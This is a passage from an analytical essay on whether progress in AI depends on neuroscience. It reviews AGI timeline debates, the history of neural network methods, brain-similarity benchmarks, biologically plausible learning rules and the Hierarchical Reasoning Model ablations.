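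Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects all of these comparisons. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that comparing them is useless for forecasting, and he thinks the same is true of computation. For example, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, while a brain uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours in 32 years. The training therefore equaled about 55,000 of these lifetimes in energy, compared with 500 in computation.

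Yudkowsky thinks that the more people know about building AGI, the less computation it will need. With enough knowledge, he thinks, they could match a human mind with less computation than the brain uses. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times per second, so the brain has to do a vast number of things at once, while a chip can perform billions of steps one after another. On his view, therefore, the brain's computation neither sets a minimum for AGI nor shows when it will arrive. He counts neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science as useful knowledge, but does not treat any of them as indispensable.

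Each side can now cite Cotra's forecast in its favor. According to *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blog's author, Scott Alexander, says the later date no longer looks plausible. Cotra's main error was to underestimate how quickly researchers would learn to get more out of the same computation. She expected improvements of about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. When another analyst put the newer numbers into a later version of the model, it predicted AGI in 2030. Alexander thinks progress has otherwise been as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed, without the change of method that Yudkowsky expected. But he acknowledges that her choice of anchors may have been lucky, and the model's date for AGI remains untested.

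### What remains of the two claims

The strict claim depends on the idea that nobody can produce an intelligence without fully understanding one. Evolution is a counterexample, and language models are a counterexample to the narrower idea that engineers can't do it. No trained system has threatened human extinction, so a defender of the claim can still insist that a system able to do so would be different, but would need a new reason to think so.

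The analogy with flight and the Bitter Lesson don't refute the claim that neuroscience limits the rate of AI progress, because both leave room for a few general ideas taken from nature. The simplest form of the claim, that AI advances only about as fast as neuroscience, is harder to defend. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Alexander, the computation available for training, adjusted for how well researchers use it, grew about 10.7-fold a year. More computation contributed a factor of 3.6 and better algorithms a factor of 3. Measured in orders of magnitude, more than half of the growth therefore came from spending, cheaper chips and longer training runs, none of which required a discovery about the brain. Defenders of the claim would have to show that the better algorithms came from brain research, or that extra computation will stop helping at a point where only brain research can.

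## How much AI has drawn on neuroscience

Many researchers believe that the methods behind today's AI came from brain research. If they did, that history would give the rate-limiting claim some support. Zador and colleagues call neuroscience "a critical driver" of past improvements in AI, and credit it with convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and the design of the ordinary computer. Samuel Gershman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, examined such claims in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024). He concluded that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain, and that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

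The word "inspiration" is too vague to settle the dispute. Under a stricter test, an advance in AI depended on neuroscience only if the finding about the brain came first, the inventors used it, and the advance would have come much later without it. Dates are easy to check, and the inventors' own papers usually show what they used. The delay cannot be measured, but it would probably have been short if somebody else reached the same method without looking at brains. The test concerns AI's capabilities, not its dangers. Even an advance that passed it would not support the strict claim, since none of the inventors fully understood the brain.

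### The artificial neuron and the perceptron

In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described a simplified neuron that is either on or off. It adds up the signals it receives and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. A unit with two inputs and a threshold of two switches on only when both inputs are on, which is the logical operation AND. Lowering the threshold to one gives OR. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of such units could carry out complicated logical calculations.

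Physiologists already knew that a nerve cell fires fully or not at all, that signals from several cells add up, and that some signals prevent firing. McCulloch and Pitts stated these facts as the assumptions of their model, although they cited only three works, all on logic.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning in 1958 with the perceptron, which he presented as a theory of how the brain stores information. He drew on Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some change makes it more effective at doing so, as Shankar and colleagues summarise it. This was still a hypothesis when Rosenblatt used it, and physiologists first reported long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of connections between cells that Allen and Greaves mentioned, in 1973. Rosenblatt's best-known learning rule differs from Hebb's because it changes connections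 only after the machine gives a wrong answer.

The artificial neuron is the idea AI most plausibly needed from neuroscience. The computer scientist Shimon Ullman points out that when Turing asked in 1950 whether machines can think, biological nervous systems were the only known systems that carried out complex computations, so early AI researchers naturally turned to them. Engineers might still have found something similar without the brain. In 1960, Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff built a comparable learning machine, starting from the theory of adaptive filters, which clean up noisy signals. But they called it an "adaptive linear neuron", so they evidently knew of McCulloch and Pitts's work.

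AI took only a small part of what physiologists knew even then. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, describe the units of modern networks as adding up weighted inputs and passing the total through a fixed curve. These units leave out spikes and most of the ways a neuron's activity changes over time, though real neurons could do the same calculation.

The case that ordinary computers drew on neuroscience is weaker. John von Neumann used McCulloch and Pitts's model neurons to describe circuits in his 1945 report on computer design. But the engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly were already planning a machine that kept its program in memory, for practical reasons unrelated to the brain.

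### Convolutional networks

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They found "simple cells", which each respond to a particular pattern of light in one small region of the visual field, and later "complex cells", which respond to a pattern anywhere in a somewhat larger region. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima cited their work when he introduced the neocognitron, an artificial network that alternates layers of units modelled on the two kinds of cell. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a simpler network of this type to read handwritten digits in 1989, and its successors came to dominate computer vision.

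Hubel and Wiesel's finding about the brain clearly came first and Fukushima used it, but Gershman objects that Fukushima also contradicted it. A convolutional network uses the same filter everywhere, whereas Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells differed from one another. The regions they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across (the sharp centre of human vision covers about one degree), and the internal layouts of those regions varied too. Some cells responded to one eye and others to both.

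The unrealistic assumption turned out to be very useful. Suppose a network applies a 5 × 5 pixel filter at 576 places in an image. If every place had its own version, training would have to set 14,400 connection strengths, but a shared filter has only 25. The 1989 paper recommends sharing as a way to reduce the number of free parameters.

Gershman shows that the inventors altered what they borrowed, but they may still have needed it. Speech recognition provides better evidence that the invention would not have been long delayed without neuroscience. In the late 1980s, Alexander Waibel and colleagues built a network that shared its filters across time, because a speech sound can occur at any moment in a recording. An engineer who wanted to recognise an object anywhere in a picture had much the same reason to share filters across space. In a 1998 paper, LeCun and colleagues traced the idea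 of local connections to the perceptrons of the early 1960s as well as to Hubel and Wiesel.

Zador and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks took decades to follow Hubel and Wiesel's work because neuroscience and AI had different aims and few people were trained in both. That may be part of the reason, but the networks also needed a good training method, more data and faster computers. Brain research did not cause the delay, since Hubel and Wiesel's finding was available 20 years before Fukushima's paper and 30 years before LeCun's.

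### Learning from errors and rewards

Neural networks are usually trained by backpropagation, which works out the change to each connection by starting from the error at the output and applying the chain rule of calculus backwards, layer by layer. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general calculation in 1970 as a way to estimate rounding errors in computer programs. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in 1986 with a paper whose four references include no experiment on a brain. They warned that the procedure, in its original form, was not a plausible model of how brains learn. One difficulty is that the error signal has to travel back through the same connection strengths as the original signal, whereas synapses mostly transmit in one direction. Neuroscientists have since taken the idea from AI and looked for ways the brain might do something similar.

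The history of temporal-difference learning is less one-sided. It is a method of learning to predict future reward, and programs use it to decide which actions are worth taking. Richard Sutton explained it in 1988 with a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the forecaster can already raise the estimate for days like Monday, without waiting for Saturday. For rewards, the rule is:

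V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the reward the program predicts from its current situation, r is the reward it receives next, and V(s′) is the reward it predicts from the next situation. The number γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. The part in square brackets is the prediction error.

In the 1990s, researchers noticed that this error resembles the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys. The cells fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once the monkey has learned that a signal precedes the juice, they fire at the signal instead, and their activity dips if the juice does not come. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published the comparison in 1997, nine years after Sutton's paper. It is one of the best-known successes of computational neuroscience, but the algorithm was not derived from the brain data it explained.

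Zador and colleagues nevertheless say that insights into animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired reinforcement learning. They are right about behaviour, since Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto studied experiments on conditioning, in which animals learn that one event predicts another. But Sutton's 1988 paper also names earlier programs that had used temporal-difference learning without anyone understanding it well, including Arthur Samuel's draughts player from the 1950s. Gershman argues that the conditioning experiments weren't enough to suggest the algorithm. Sutton and Barto had much the same experiments to explain when they wrote about conditioning in 1981 and in 1990, but only the 1990 account used temporal-difference learning. By then they had worked out the structure of the engineering problem.

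Experience replay was first justified on engineering grounds and only later described as inspired by the brain. DeepMind used it in a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical and make poor training material, so the program stored its experiences and learned from a random selection of them. DeepMind's first paper on the system, in 2013, credited the technique to Long-Ji Lin, who introduced it for robots in the early 1990s because experience is hard to collect and wasteful to discard after one use. The 2015 paper in *Nature* called replay "biologically inspired" and added two references on memory in the brain. In their 2017 review, Hassabis and colleagues wrote that theories of how the brain's memory systems interact had directly inspired replay.

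Rats seem to replay experience during sleep, when cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, become active again in patterns that reflect where the animal has been. A study reported early signs of this in 1989, and Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found clearer evidence in 1994. The 1989 study could have influenced Lin, but the reasons he gave did not depend on it. DeepMind's researchers may well have had the hippocampus in mind, since several of them were neuroscientists, but they already had a working technique from robotics.

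### Attention and the transformer

The transformer is the type of network behind most current language models. Its central operation, attention, lets each word draw information from other words. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, a network has to connect "it" with the trophy. For each word, the transformer scores how relevant every available word is, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the information from those words.

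Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced a version of attention for machine translation in 2014. Earlier systems compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers and did badly on long sentences, so the three let their system refer back to the original words. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, "Attention Is All You Need", cites work on machine learning and language but no neuroscience.

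Zador and colleagues later said that attention in the brain "loosely inspired" attention-based networks, while Shankar and colleagues said that transformer attention mirrors processes in the cortex. A resemblance would not show that transformer attention came from neuroscience, and the resemblance is limited. Psychologists usually think of attention as a way to select a few things when the brain cannot process everything, whereas a transformer processes all the words, which is why it takes so much computation. Some earlier vision programs did imitate the way people move their eyes around a scene, so the word "attention" may have come into AI partly from the study of people.

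| Advance | Brain finding | Order in time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCulloch-Pitts neuron (1943) | Nerve cells add up signals and fire fully or not at all | Finding first | Dependent |
| Perceptron (1958) | Hebb's hypothesis about connections (1949) | Hypothesis first, evidence later | Probably dependent, mainly through the 1943 neuron |
| Convolutional networks (1980–1989) | Cells in the visual cortex that respond to local patterns (from 1959) | Finding first | Inventors used it, but a long delay without it is doubtful |
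| Backpropagation (1970–1986) | None | Does not apply | Not dependent |
| Temporal-difference learning (1988) | Dopamine activity resembles prediction errors (1990s) | Algorithm first | Not dependent on neuroscience, though psychology helped |
| Experience replay (early 1990s, Atari in 2013) | Cells in the hippocampus reactivate during sleep (1989 and 1994) | Nearly simultaneous | Probably not dependent |
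| Attention in transformers (2014–2017) | Brains select some signals over others | Findings first | Not dependent |

### Two readings of the same history

The fullest case that AI has drawn on neuroscience is *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017). Its lead author, Demis Hassabis, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and co-founded DeepMind. The review calls the human brain the only proof that general intelligence is possible, and recommends neuroscience as a source of new algorithms and a check on existing ones. It argues that if engineers invent a method and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, the method is more likely to be part of a generally intelligent system.

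Gershman agrees about the check, which he calls convergence, but not about the source. He thinks researchers cannot derive computational principles from recordings of neurons alone, because they have to know what kind of structure to look for. Neuroscientists got many of their best ideas from other fields. For instance, Claude Shannon's information theory led to theories of how the senses encode signals efficiently. If Gershman is right, the rate-limiting claim is partly backwards, because progress in neuroscience often depends on earlier ideas from engineering and mathematics.

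His choice of cases favours his conclusion. He looks closely at convolutional networks and reinforcement learning but mentions the McCulloch-Pitts neuron, the case where AI drew most on neuroscience, only in passing. A test that looks for specific findings in specific inventions also misses how loose inspiration can determine which approaches researchers pursue. Neural networks were out of favour for long periods, and Hinton and others kept working on them partly because they were convinced that the brain must learn in a similar way. Without the brain as an example, fewer people might have persisted.

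But a general picture of the brain that was available by about 1950 sustained them, which gives little reason to think that the next advance in AI requires a new discovery about the brain. Zador and colleagues themselves write that the guidance AI still gets from neuroscience often comes from findings that are decades old, and that the fields exchange ideas far less than they used to, which they regret as a missed opportunity. This means AI improved very quickly while taking little from current brain research, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the rate-limiting claim. Defenders of the claim can still say that AI has been using up old ideas, and The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) suggests that neuroscience may yet "unveil secrets for AI" in the long term.

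### What citations can measure

Famous cases may not be typical, so some researchers have counted citations instead. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers and their references, to see which fields AI papers have cited since 1950. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. The paper also found that AI relies less and less on psychology and cognitive science, though this is only indirect evidence about neuroscience.

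In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra reports from a citation analysis that the connection between the two fields is growing but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, and much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte writes that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles".

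Two commentaries listed on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page disagree with the emphasis. One argues that citations may underestimate the influence, and proposes following the people who carried ideas between the fields. The other sees the rising number of brain-inspired AI papers as a sign of substantial influence. That number can rise while such papers' share of all AI papers falls, because AI research as a whole is growing so fast.

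ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, counted about 31,000 articles on both AI and neuroscience published between 2018 and 2023 (ETO, 2025). Annual output grew by 164%, but the articles made up only 2% of AI research, and only 4% of them had an author from a private company. The count is by topic, so it could include papers that use AI to analyse brain scans but contribute nothing to AI.

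Other studies examine how neuroscience has taken up AI, not how much AI has drawn on neuroscience. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) divides neuroscience papers into those related to AI and the rest, and finds that the fields the two groups cite have grown steadily more alike. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) maps neuroscience by topic and finds that, since the 1990s, citations to AI-related papers have spread less widely across the map than citations to other papers.

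Citations are a poor measure of how much AI depends on neuroscience. McCulloch and Pitts cited no physiology in the paper that drew most on it, and DeepMind cited brain research for a technique it had already used without such citations. Citation counts are more useful for showing trends, and they are consistent with the view of Zador and colleagues that AI now draws mainly on older neuroscience.

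### What researchers expected

In 2012 and 2013, shortly before neural networks came to dominate the field, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) asked experts which approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose several. Of the 549 people invited, 170 responded: 72 from two conferences on AGI, 43 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 29 from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, and 26 from the Greek association for AI. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences. Response rates ranged from 65% among the AGI attendees to 10% among the Greek researchers. PT-AI's results page for the survey lists 107 respondents as computer scientists and only three as working in biology or neuroscience.

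| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Methods discovered in computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large collections of data | 35.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |

Many computer scientists evidently expected brain research to help. Support for whole brain emulation was much more concentrated. It was 46% among the AGI attendees, who cast about two-thirds of the votes for it, and zero among the most cited authors.

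So far, the approaches that respondents ranked just below computational neuroscience have done better. Developers built today's language models by training large neural networks on huge datasets with fast hardware. The leading systems do not copy any particular brain, and their central methods did not come from an algorithm that neuroscientists discovered since the survey. The ranking was not far wrong, since computational neuroscience beat neural networks by only about four votes. The respondents were also predicting what would lead to machines able to do most jobs, and a defender of neuroscience can say that its contribution is still to come.

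Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they predicted, so those who thought neuroscience mattered did not tend to expect a longer wait. They also published results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 89 participants said when they expected people to understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Half said it would take at least a century or never happen, while 6% thought people already understood enough.

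## Whether more brain-like systems are more capable

If progress in AI depended on knowledge of the brain, systems that resemble the brain more closely should tend to perform better. Some researchers have tested this by comparing activity inside artificial networks with brain recordings. Others have added brain-like parts or learning rules to a network and measured whether it improved. These results bear on the rate-limiting claim because they concern capability, not danger. They matter little to the strict claim, since a network can resemble a brain without anyone understanding either.

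### Comparing networks with monkey brains

To score a vision network's similarity to a brain, researchers show a monkey hundreds or thousands of pictures and record how strongly each neuron responds. They give the network the same pictures and record the activity of the units in one layer. For each neuron, they find the weighted sum of the units' activity that best matches the neuron's responses, then check how well the same weights predict its responses to pictures left out of the fit. Neurons are noisy, so even a perfect model would make some errors, and researchers divide the result by the highest score the noise allows. For example, if the correlation between predicted and actual responses is 0.4 and the noise allows 0.8, the score is 0.5. They repeat this for every layer and keep the highest score.

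In 2018, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, a public benchmark based on this method. It compares networks with several visual areas in macaques. It also measures whether a network succeeds and fails on the same images as people, according to *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022).

Early results suggested that more brain-like systems were more capable. The better a network was at naming the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the better it predicted the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which monkeys use to recognise objects. The correlation was 0.92, where 1 is perfect, though it was weaker among the most accurate networks.

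*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) found that the relation had since reversed. On three sets of recordings from the Brain-Score website, the networks that did best on ImageNet were now worse at predicting the responses of IT neurons. Linsley and colleagues then tested 135 networks on recordings from 95 neurons in two other monkeys and found the same trade-off. One network with 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the responses no better than another with 74.3%. The most accurate networks often responded strongly to the background of a picture, while the neurons responded to faces and other objects.

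These recordings came from areas that the researchers had located by their response to faces, and each monkey saw only 14 images, though in many positions. The website's recordings do not have these weaknesses, which makes the result more convincing.

A later analysis of several hundred networks, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), found that Brain-Score results peaked at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Networks at that level explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate ones explained less. In a comparison with people, 111 networks matched human accuracy and four surpassed it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, was no more similar to IT cortex than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

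As engineers built networks that classify photographs better than people do, the networks became less like the visual cortex. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that capability depends on resemblance to the brain. Resemblance may still have helped early on, when networks became more brain-like as they improved. Accuracy and resemblance also don't have to conflict. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to rely on the parts of an image that people had marked as important, and all six predicted the neurons' activity better than ordinary networks did, without losing accuracy.

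### What a similarity score leaves out

A high score for predicting neural activity does not show that a network works as the brain does. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared networks with very different designs and found that, after training, they predicted the activity of monkey neurons almost equally well. In three of the four visual areas tested, the networks' scores had a standard deviation below 0.03. A flexible enough fit can find useful units in many different networks, so researchers cannot infer the brain's mechanism from the score.

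An overall score for similarity to the brain can also depend heavily on a single measure. CORnet-S, a small network with brain-inspired loops that feed activity back into a layer, had the highest score in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), with 0.471. DenseNet-169, an ordinary convolutional network, scored 0.412. The overall score is the average of four measures, and the whole lead came from the one that concerns the timing of neural responses, on which every other network in the table scored zero. On the other three, CORnet-S averaged 0.544 and DenseNet-169 averaged 0.549. The loops may well make CORnet-S more like a brain, but the overall score makes its advantage look more general than it was.

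Even a perfect score would not mean that anyone understood the visual system. Linsley and colleagues point out that a network that predicts the visual system may only replace one system that nobody can explain with another. Engineers might still use such a network, but it would not supply the theory that Allen and Greaves thought AI needed.

### Language models and the language network

Researchers compare language models with people in much the same way. They give both the same sentences and use the model's activity to predict recordings from the person's brain. They usually study the "language network", a group of regions on the left side of the brain that respond to language but hardly at all to music or arithmetic. People with damage confined to these regions lose language but can still reason and do mathematics.

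AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, measured how language models' similarity to the brain's language network changes during training. They used eight sizes of Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies at many stages of training, and compared the copies from 34 stages with five sets of brain recordings. The similarity hardly changed over the first 128 million tokens of text, then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and stayed about level until training ended at 300 billion.

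The models' command of grammar followed a similar course. Their scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning started rising later and kept rising after their similarity to the brain had levelled off. Larger models were not reliably more brain-like when the researchers compared the same number of units in each.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also used reading times from 180 people. Readers slow down at words they find hard to process, and early in the models' training these tended to be words the models predicted badly. This match weakened as the models became better than people at predicting the next word. The models had apparently started to use statistical regularities in text that readers don't use.

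The result suggests that a model can get better at reasoning without becoming more like the language network. This is weaker evidence against a link between brain-likeness and capability than the results for vision, because people do not seem to reason with their language network either. As the models improved, they might have become more like brain regions that AlKhamissi and colleagues did not compare them with. The largest model they tested also has only 6.9 billion parameters, and all the brain recordings came from people hearing or reading English.

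A more direct test is to change how brain-like a model is and see whether its ability changes too. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, did this with three small language models: BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. They trained each model to become worse at predicting people's brain scans while remaining equally good at predicting words. The scans came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio programme. For comparison, they trained other copies the same way but with the scans in shuffled order, so that the training did not remove information about the brain's response to the text.

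The copies that had lost their similarity did worse overall on more than 200 language tests. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama, but for GPT-2 it narrowly missed statistical significance on one set of scans and was inconsistent on the other. Merlin and Toneva also trained copies to predict the scans better, and these beat the shuffled copies in every setting. The shuffled training could itself have done some damage, so the fairest comparison is with the original models, which the brain-trained copies beat in most but not all settings.

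Merlin and Toneva conclude that similarity to the brain is important for linguistic ability. Another explanation is that scans of people reading carry information about the grammar and meaning of the text. Training that removes whatever helps predict the scans would also remove some of the model's knowledge of grammar and meaning, even if the model stored it quite differently from the brain. The gains from training on scans are harder to explain away and suggest that brain data can improve a small model. A large model may not need such data, since it could already have learned the same things from text.

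### Learning rules that a brain could use

Backpropagation is not a plausible account of how brains learn, partly because it sends errors back through the same connection strengths that carried the signal forward. The errors also don't change the activity of the units they pass through, unlike any feedback that neuroscientists have found in the brain. If more brain-like systems were more capable, one might expect learning rules without these features to do at least as well as backpropagation.

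Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, tested two families of alternatives to backpropagation. Feedback alignment sends the errors back through fixed random connections instead of copies of the forward ones. Target propagation trains a second set of connections to run the network in reverse, from the correct answer back to the activity each layer should have produced. Each layer then adjusts its own connections to get closer to that activity. A variant called difference target propagation also corrects for mistakes in the reverse calculation.

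Some of these methods came close to backpropagation on handwritten digits and on small photographs in ten categories, but none did on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

| Learning method on ImageNet | First guess wrong | Correct answer not among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Difference target propagation (better of two versions) | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| Feedback alignment | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| Backpropagation | 71.4% | 49.1% |
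| Backpropagation in a convolutional network | 63.9% | 40.2% |

The networks in the first three rows lack the shared filters of a convolutional network. Bartunov and colleagues left the filters out because they would require many neurons to keep exactly the same connection strengths, and nobody has found evidence that real neurons do this. Backpropagation did better with the shared filters, so the less brain-like design again performed better.

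Bartunov and colleagues warned that it would be premature to dismiss target propagation, since engineers had spent years adapting network designs to backpropagation and hardly any time on alternatives. Hardware also puts these alternatives at a disadvantage. One variant of feedback alignment needed so many extra connections that it did not fit in the memory of a 16-gigabyte graphics chip.

The experiment also compared backpropagation with rules people had invented to satisfy a few biological constraints, not with the brain's own rule, which nobody knows. So its result is compatible with Byrnes's view that the brain has an excellent learning algorithm. But it shows that copying known features of the brain doesn't automatically help.

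Later work has narrowed the gap. Within months of Bartunov's paper, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) reported results close to backpropagation's on ImageNet. Its learning rule requires backward connections to match the forward ones in sign (strengthening or weakening) but not in size. This is more plausible than requiring exact copies, though a brain would still need some way to keep the signs matched.

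Predictive coding is another candidate. Each layer predicts the activity of its neighbour, and the network learns from the local prediction errors. These networks used to become unreliable when they had many layers. In 2025, Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained them with up to 128 layers, though only on simple image tasks.

Spiking networks imitate the way neurons communicate in brief pulses. In September 2025, Chinese researchers presented SpikingBrain, a spiking language model with 7 billion parameters. They adapted it from an existing conventional model, so most of its ability came from ordinary training. They mainly wanted to process long texts more efficiently, and they reported performance comparable to, but not better than, that of conventional open models.

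These results are a reason not to treat the failure in 2018 as final, especially as neural networks in general were once out of favour too. But a rule that catches up with backpropagation would only show that brain-like learning is one way to build capable AI. The rate-limiting claim is true only if brain-like learning is the only way, or at least if the existing method stops improving first.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

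In June 2025 a model that explicitly drew on neuroscience attracted wide attention. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI laboratory in Singapore, presented it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). The model has only 27 million parameters, and Wang and colleagues said it had learned from just 1,000 examples, yet it did well on hard Sudoku puzzles, mazes and the ARC-AGI benchmark. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

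Wang and colleagues attributed the results to a structure inspired by the brain, which handles information at several levels and speeds. The model has a slow module for planning and a fast module for details, which take turns updating its internal state until it produces an answer. An outer loop then feeds the result back in for another round, and the model learns when to stop.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* checked these claims. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model on 100 unpublished puzzles. The model solved 32%, less than the 41% its developers had reported on public puzzles, but ARC Prize still considered the result impressive for such a small model. It solved 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

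ARC Prize then ran an ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system and measuring how much performance falls. If that part is responsible for the results, the score should drop sharply. When ARC Prize replaced the two brain-inspired modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score fell by at most about five percentage points. The modules' real advantage may have been even smaller, because they used more computation and nobody had tuned the transformer for the task.

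The outer loop mattered much more. Letting the model revise its answer once added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds gained more than 15 points even when it answered the test puzzles in a single round.

The small number of training examples was also less remarkable than it sounded. The developers made up to 1,000 altered copies of each training puzzle by rotating it, flipping it or swapping its colours. They also trained the model on the worked examples, but not the answers, from the puzzles later used to test it. The rules allowed this, but it meant the model had already been trained on part of every test puzzle. ARC Prize trained a version only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, and it still scored 31%. The model identifies each puzzle by a label it learned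 in training, so it cannot attempt a puzzle that was not in its training data.

The outer loop is weak evidence that the designers needed neuroscience, although it could also be called brain-like because brains are full of feedback connections. ARC Prize points out that the Universal Transformer, an earlier network from machine learning, already had a similar loop and a similar way of deciding when to stop.

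Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, removed the hierarchy altogether. Her Tiny Recursive Model is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly improves its own answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, better than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and most large language models of the time, though leading language models have since done far better. The simpler, less brain-like design did better than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the rate-limiting claim were true.

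The smaller model has similar limits. According to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), it gains almost 11 points by producing 1,000 answers to altered versions of a puzzle and taking a vote. It gets every puzzle wrong when given a blank or random label instead of the correct one. Neither model comes close to general intelligence, so the comparison mainly shows that researchers should test a brain-inspired explanation before accepting it.

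Later studies have also questioned whether the Hierarchical Reasoning Model reasons the way its name suggests. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that the model's internal state can settle at several stable points, some of which correspond to wrong answers. The model tends to stop at the first one it reaches, usually the nearest to its starting point. The researchers used this finding to improve the model considerably, without any new discovery about the brain.

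### A front end copied from the visual cortex

The clearest benefit of copying the brain is more reliable image recognition. Convolutional networks fail on adversarial images, even when the alterations are too small for people to see. They also make mistakes on blurred or grainy pictures that people recognise easily.

Dapello, Marques and colleagues, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020), first noticed that networks whose internal activity better matched the primary visual cortex, or V1, were harder to fool with such alterations. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They then built networks that begin with a simulation of V1. The simulation contains filters that respond to edges at particular angles and sizes, units modelled on the simple and complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in V1, and random noise like that of real neurons.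 The filters stay fixed during training, while the ordinary convolutional network that follows the simulation learns as usual.

The resulting networks kept most of their accuracy on normal photographs. On a combined test of deliberate alterations and common kinds of image damage, they beat the same networks without the front end by 18% and the best existing defences by 3%. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the researchers added a brain-like part and measured the improvement. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) found that simulating the processing that happens before signals reach the cortex also made networks more robust.

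However, the gains against ordinary image damage were small, and different versions of the V1 simulation helped with different kinds of damage. The simulation makes a network's existing ability more reliable but does not give it a new one. It also only narrowly outperformed the best defences that did not copy V1.

The success also depended on decades of research into V1, one of the best-understood parts of the brain. Dapello and colleagues could copy it because neuroscientists already had a working mathematical description of how its cells respond. Nobody has a comparable description of the regions that people use to plan or reason, so engineers cannot yet copy those abilities in the same way.

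## How close neuroscience is to understanding or copying a brain

Neuroscientists understand the primary visual cortex unusually well, but the sceptics' third premise is that a comparable understanding of general intelligence is far off. This premise is easy to defend if it refers to the full understanding that the strict claim demands, since nobody fully understands even a tiny worm's nervous system. It is harder to judge for the rate-limiting claim, which may require understanding only some of the brain's procedures. Copying a brain, an approach Cannon defended against Allen and Greaves, might also make such understanding unnecessary.

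### A worm with 302 neurons

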